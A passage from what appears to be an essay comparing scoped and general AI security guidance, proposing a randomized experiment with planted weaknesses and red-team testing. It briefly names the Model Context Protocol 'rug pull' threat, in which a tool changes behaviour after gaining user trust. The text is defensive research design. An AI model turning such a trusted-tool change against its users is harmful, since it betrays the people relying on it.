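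*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) makes a similar criticism of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the machine learning principles from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It describes them as valuable for setting expectations but "primarily normative", meaning they mostly describe what organisations ought to do. Emphasising this weakness helps the paper's case for its own system of executable rules, but the undefined "acceptable limits" in NIST's framework are a good example of it.

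Vagueness also weakens the argument that a general list is harder to evade. A supplier can't escape such a list by relabelling its product, but if the list is vague, the supplier may be able to satisfy it with very little work.

However, a scoped list can still be too general. *MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. One is the "rug pull", in which a tool's behaviour changes after the user has come to trust it. OWASP's list for agents is much narrower than a list for all AI, but the rug pull falls under several of its categories and matches none precisely, which makes the list less useful to engineers working on the protocol.

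A general item can be precise if it includes a test or requires a record, as the specialists suggested for the ICO's advice on data protection officers. Writing one test that suits very different systems is harder. For AI data centres, FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends an overlay or profile for the specialised hardware, built on an established baseline such as NIST's high baseline. That recommendation isn't evidence that the method works.

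### What a direct test would need

Nobody appears to have given teams scoped and general AI guidance for the same system and compared the results. Such a test could use a working copy of the recruitment firm's scoring model and CV-reading assistant, because that system fits two categories. The organisers would plant known weaknesses, such as an account that can both retrain and release the model.

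They would then randomly assign each team one of four sets of guidance: short and general, long and general, short and scoped, or long and scoped. This would separate the effect of scope from the effect of length, which the air-traffic experiment could not do. All four sets should have the same layout, and a fifth group with no guidance would show whether any of them helped. Some of the teams with scoped guidance should have to choose the relevant documents themselves, since choosing badly is one of the risks of scoping.

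The organisers could measure all four benefits:

- Reviewers who don't know which guidance a team used would judge whether each control it chose was relevant.
- The organisers would count how many planted weaknesses each team found.
- Inspectors would check the system's settings instead of relying on the team's report.
- Testers would attack each system for a fixed number of hours, again without knowing which guidance the team had.

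Each system would also have to keep processing ordinary applications, because a team could defeat most attacks on the assistant by switching it off.

The test would need many more than nine teams. By the usual calculation, comparing two groups takes about 17 teams in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how much teams' results vary. Detecting half that difference would take about 64 in each. In the four-group design, every team counts towards the comparisons of both scope and length, so nine teams per group, or 36 in all, would be enough to detect a one-standard-deviation difference in either. The organisers should then repeat the test on a different system, such as a maintenance model, in case one set of guidance suited the first system particularly well.

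Even a good experiment of this kind would cover only a few days of work. To study real attacks, an industry body could give a new overlay to some randomly chosen members a year before the rest and compare the two groups' incidents. Without random selection, the first firms to adopt the overlay might be those that already had the best security. Reported incidents could still mislead, because a firm that improves its monitoring will notice more attacks. The industry body could get a fairer comparison by running the same harmless test attacks against every member, with their permission.
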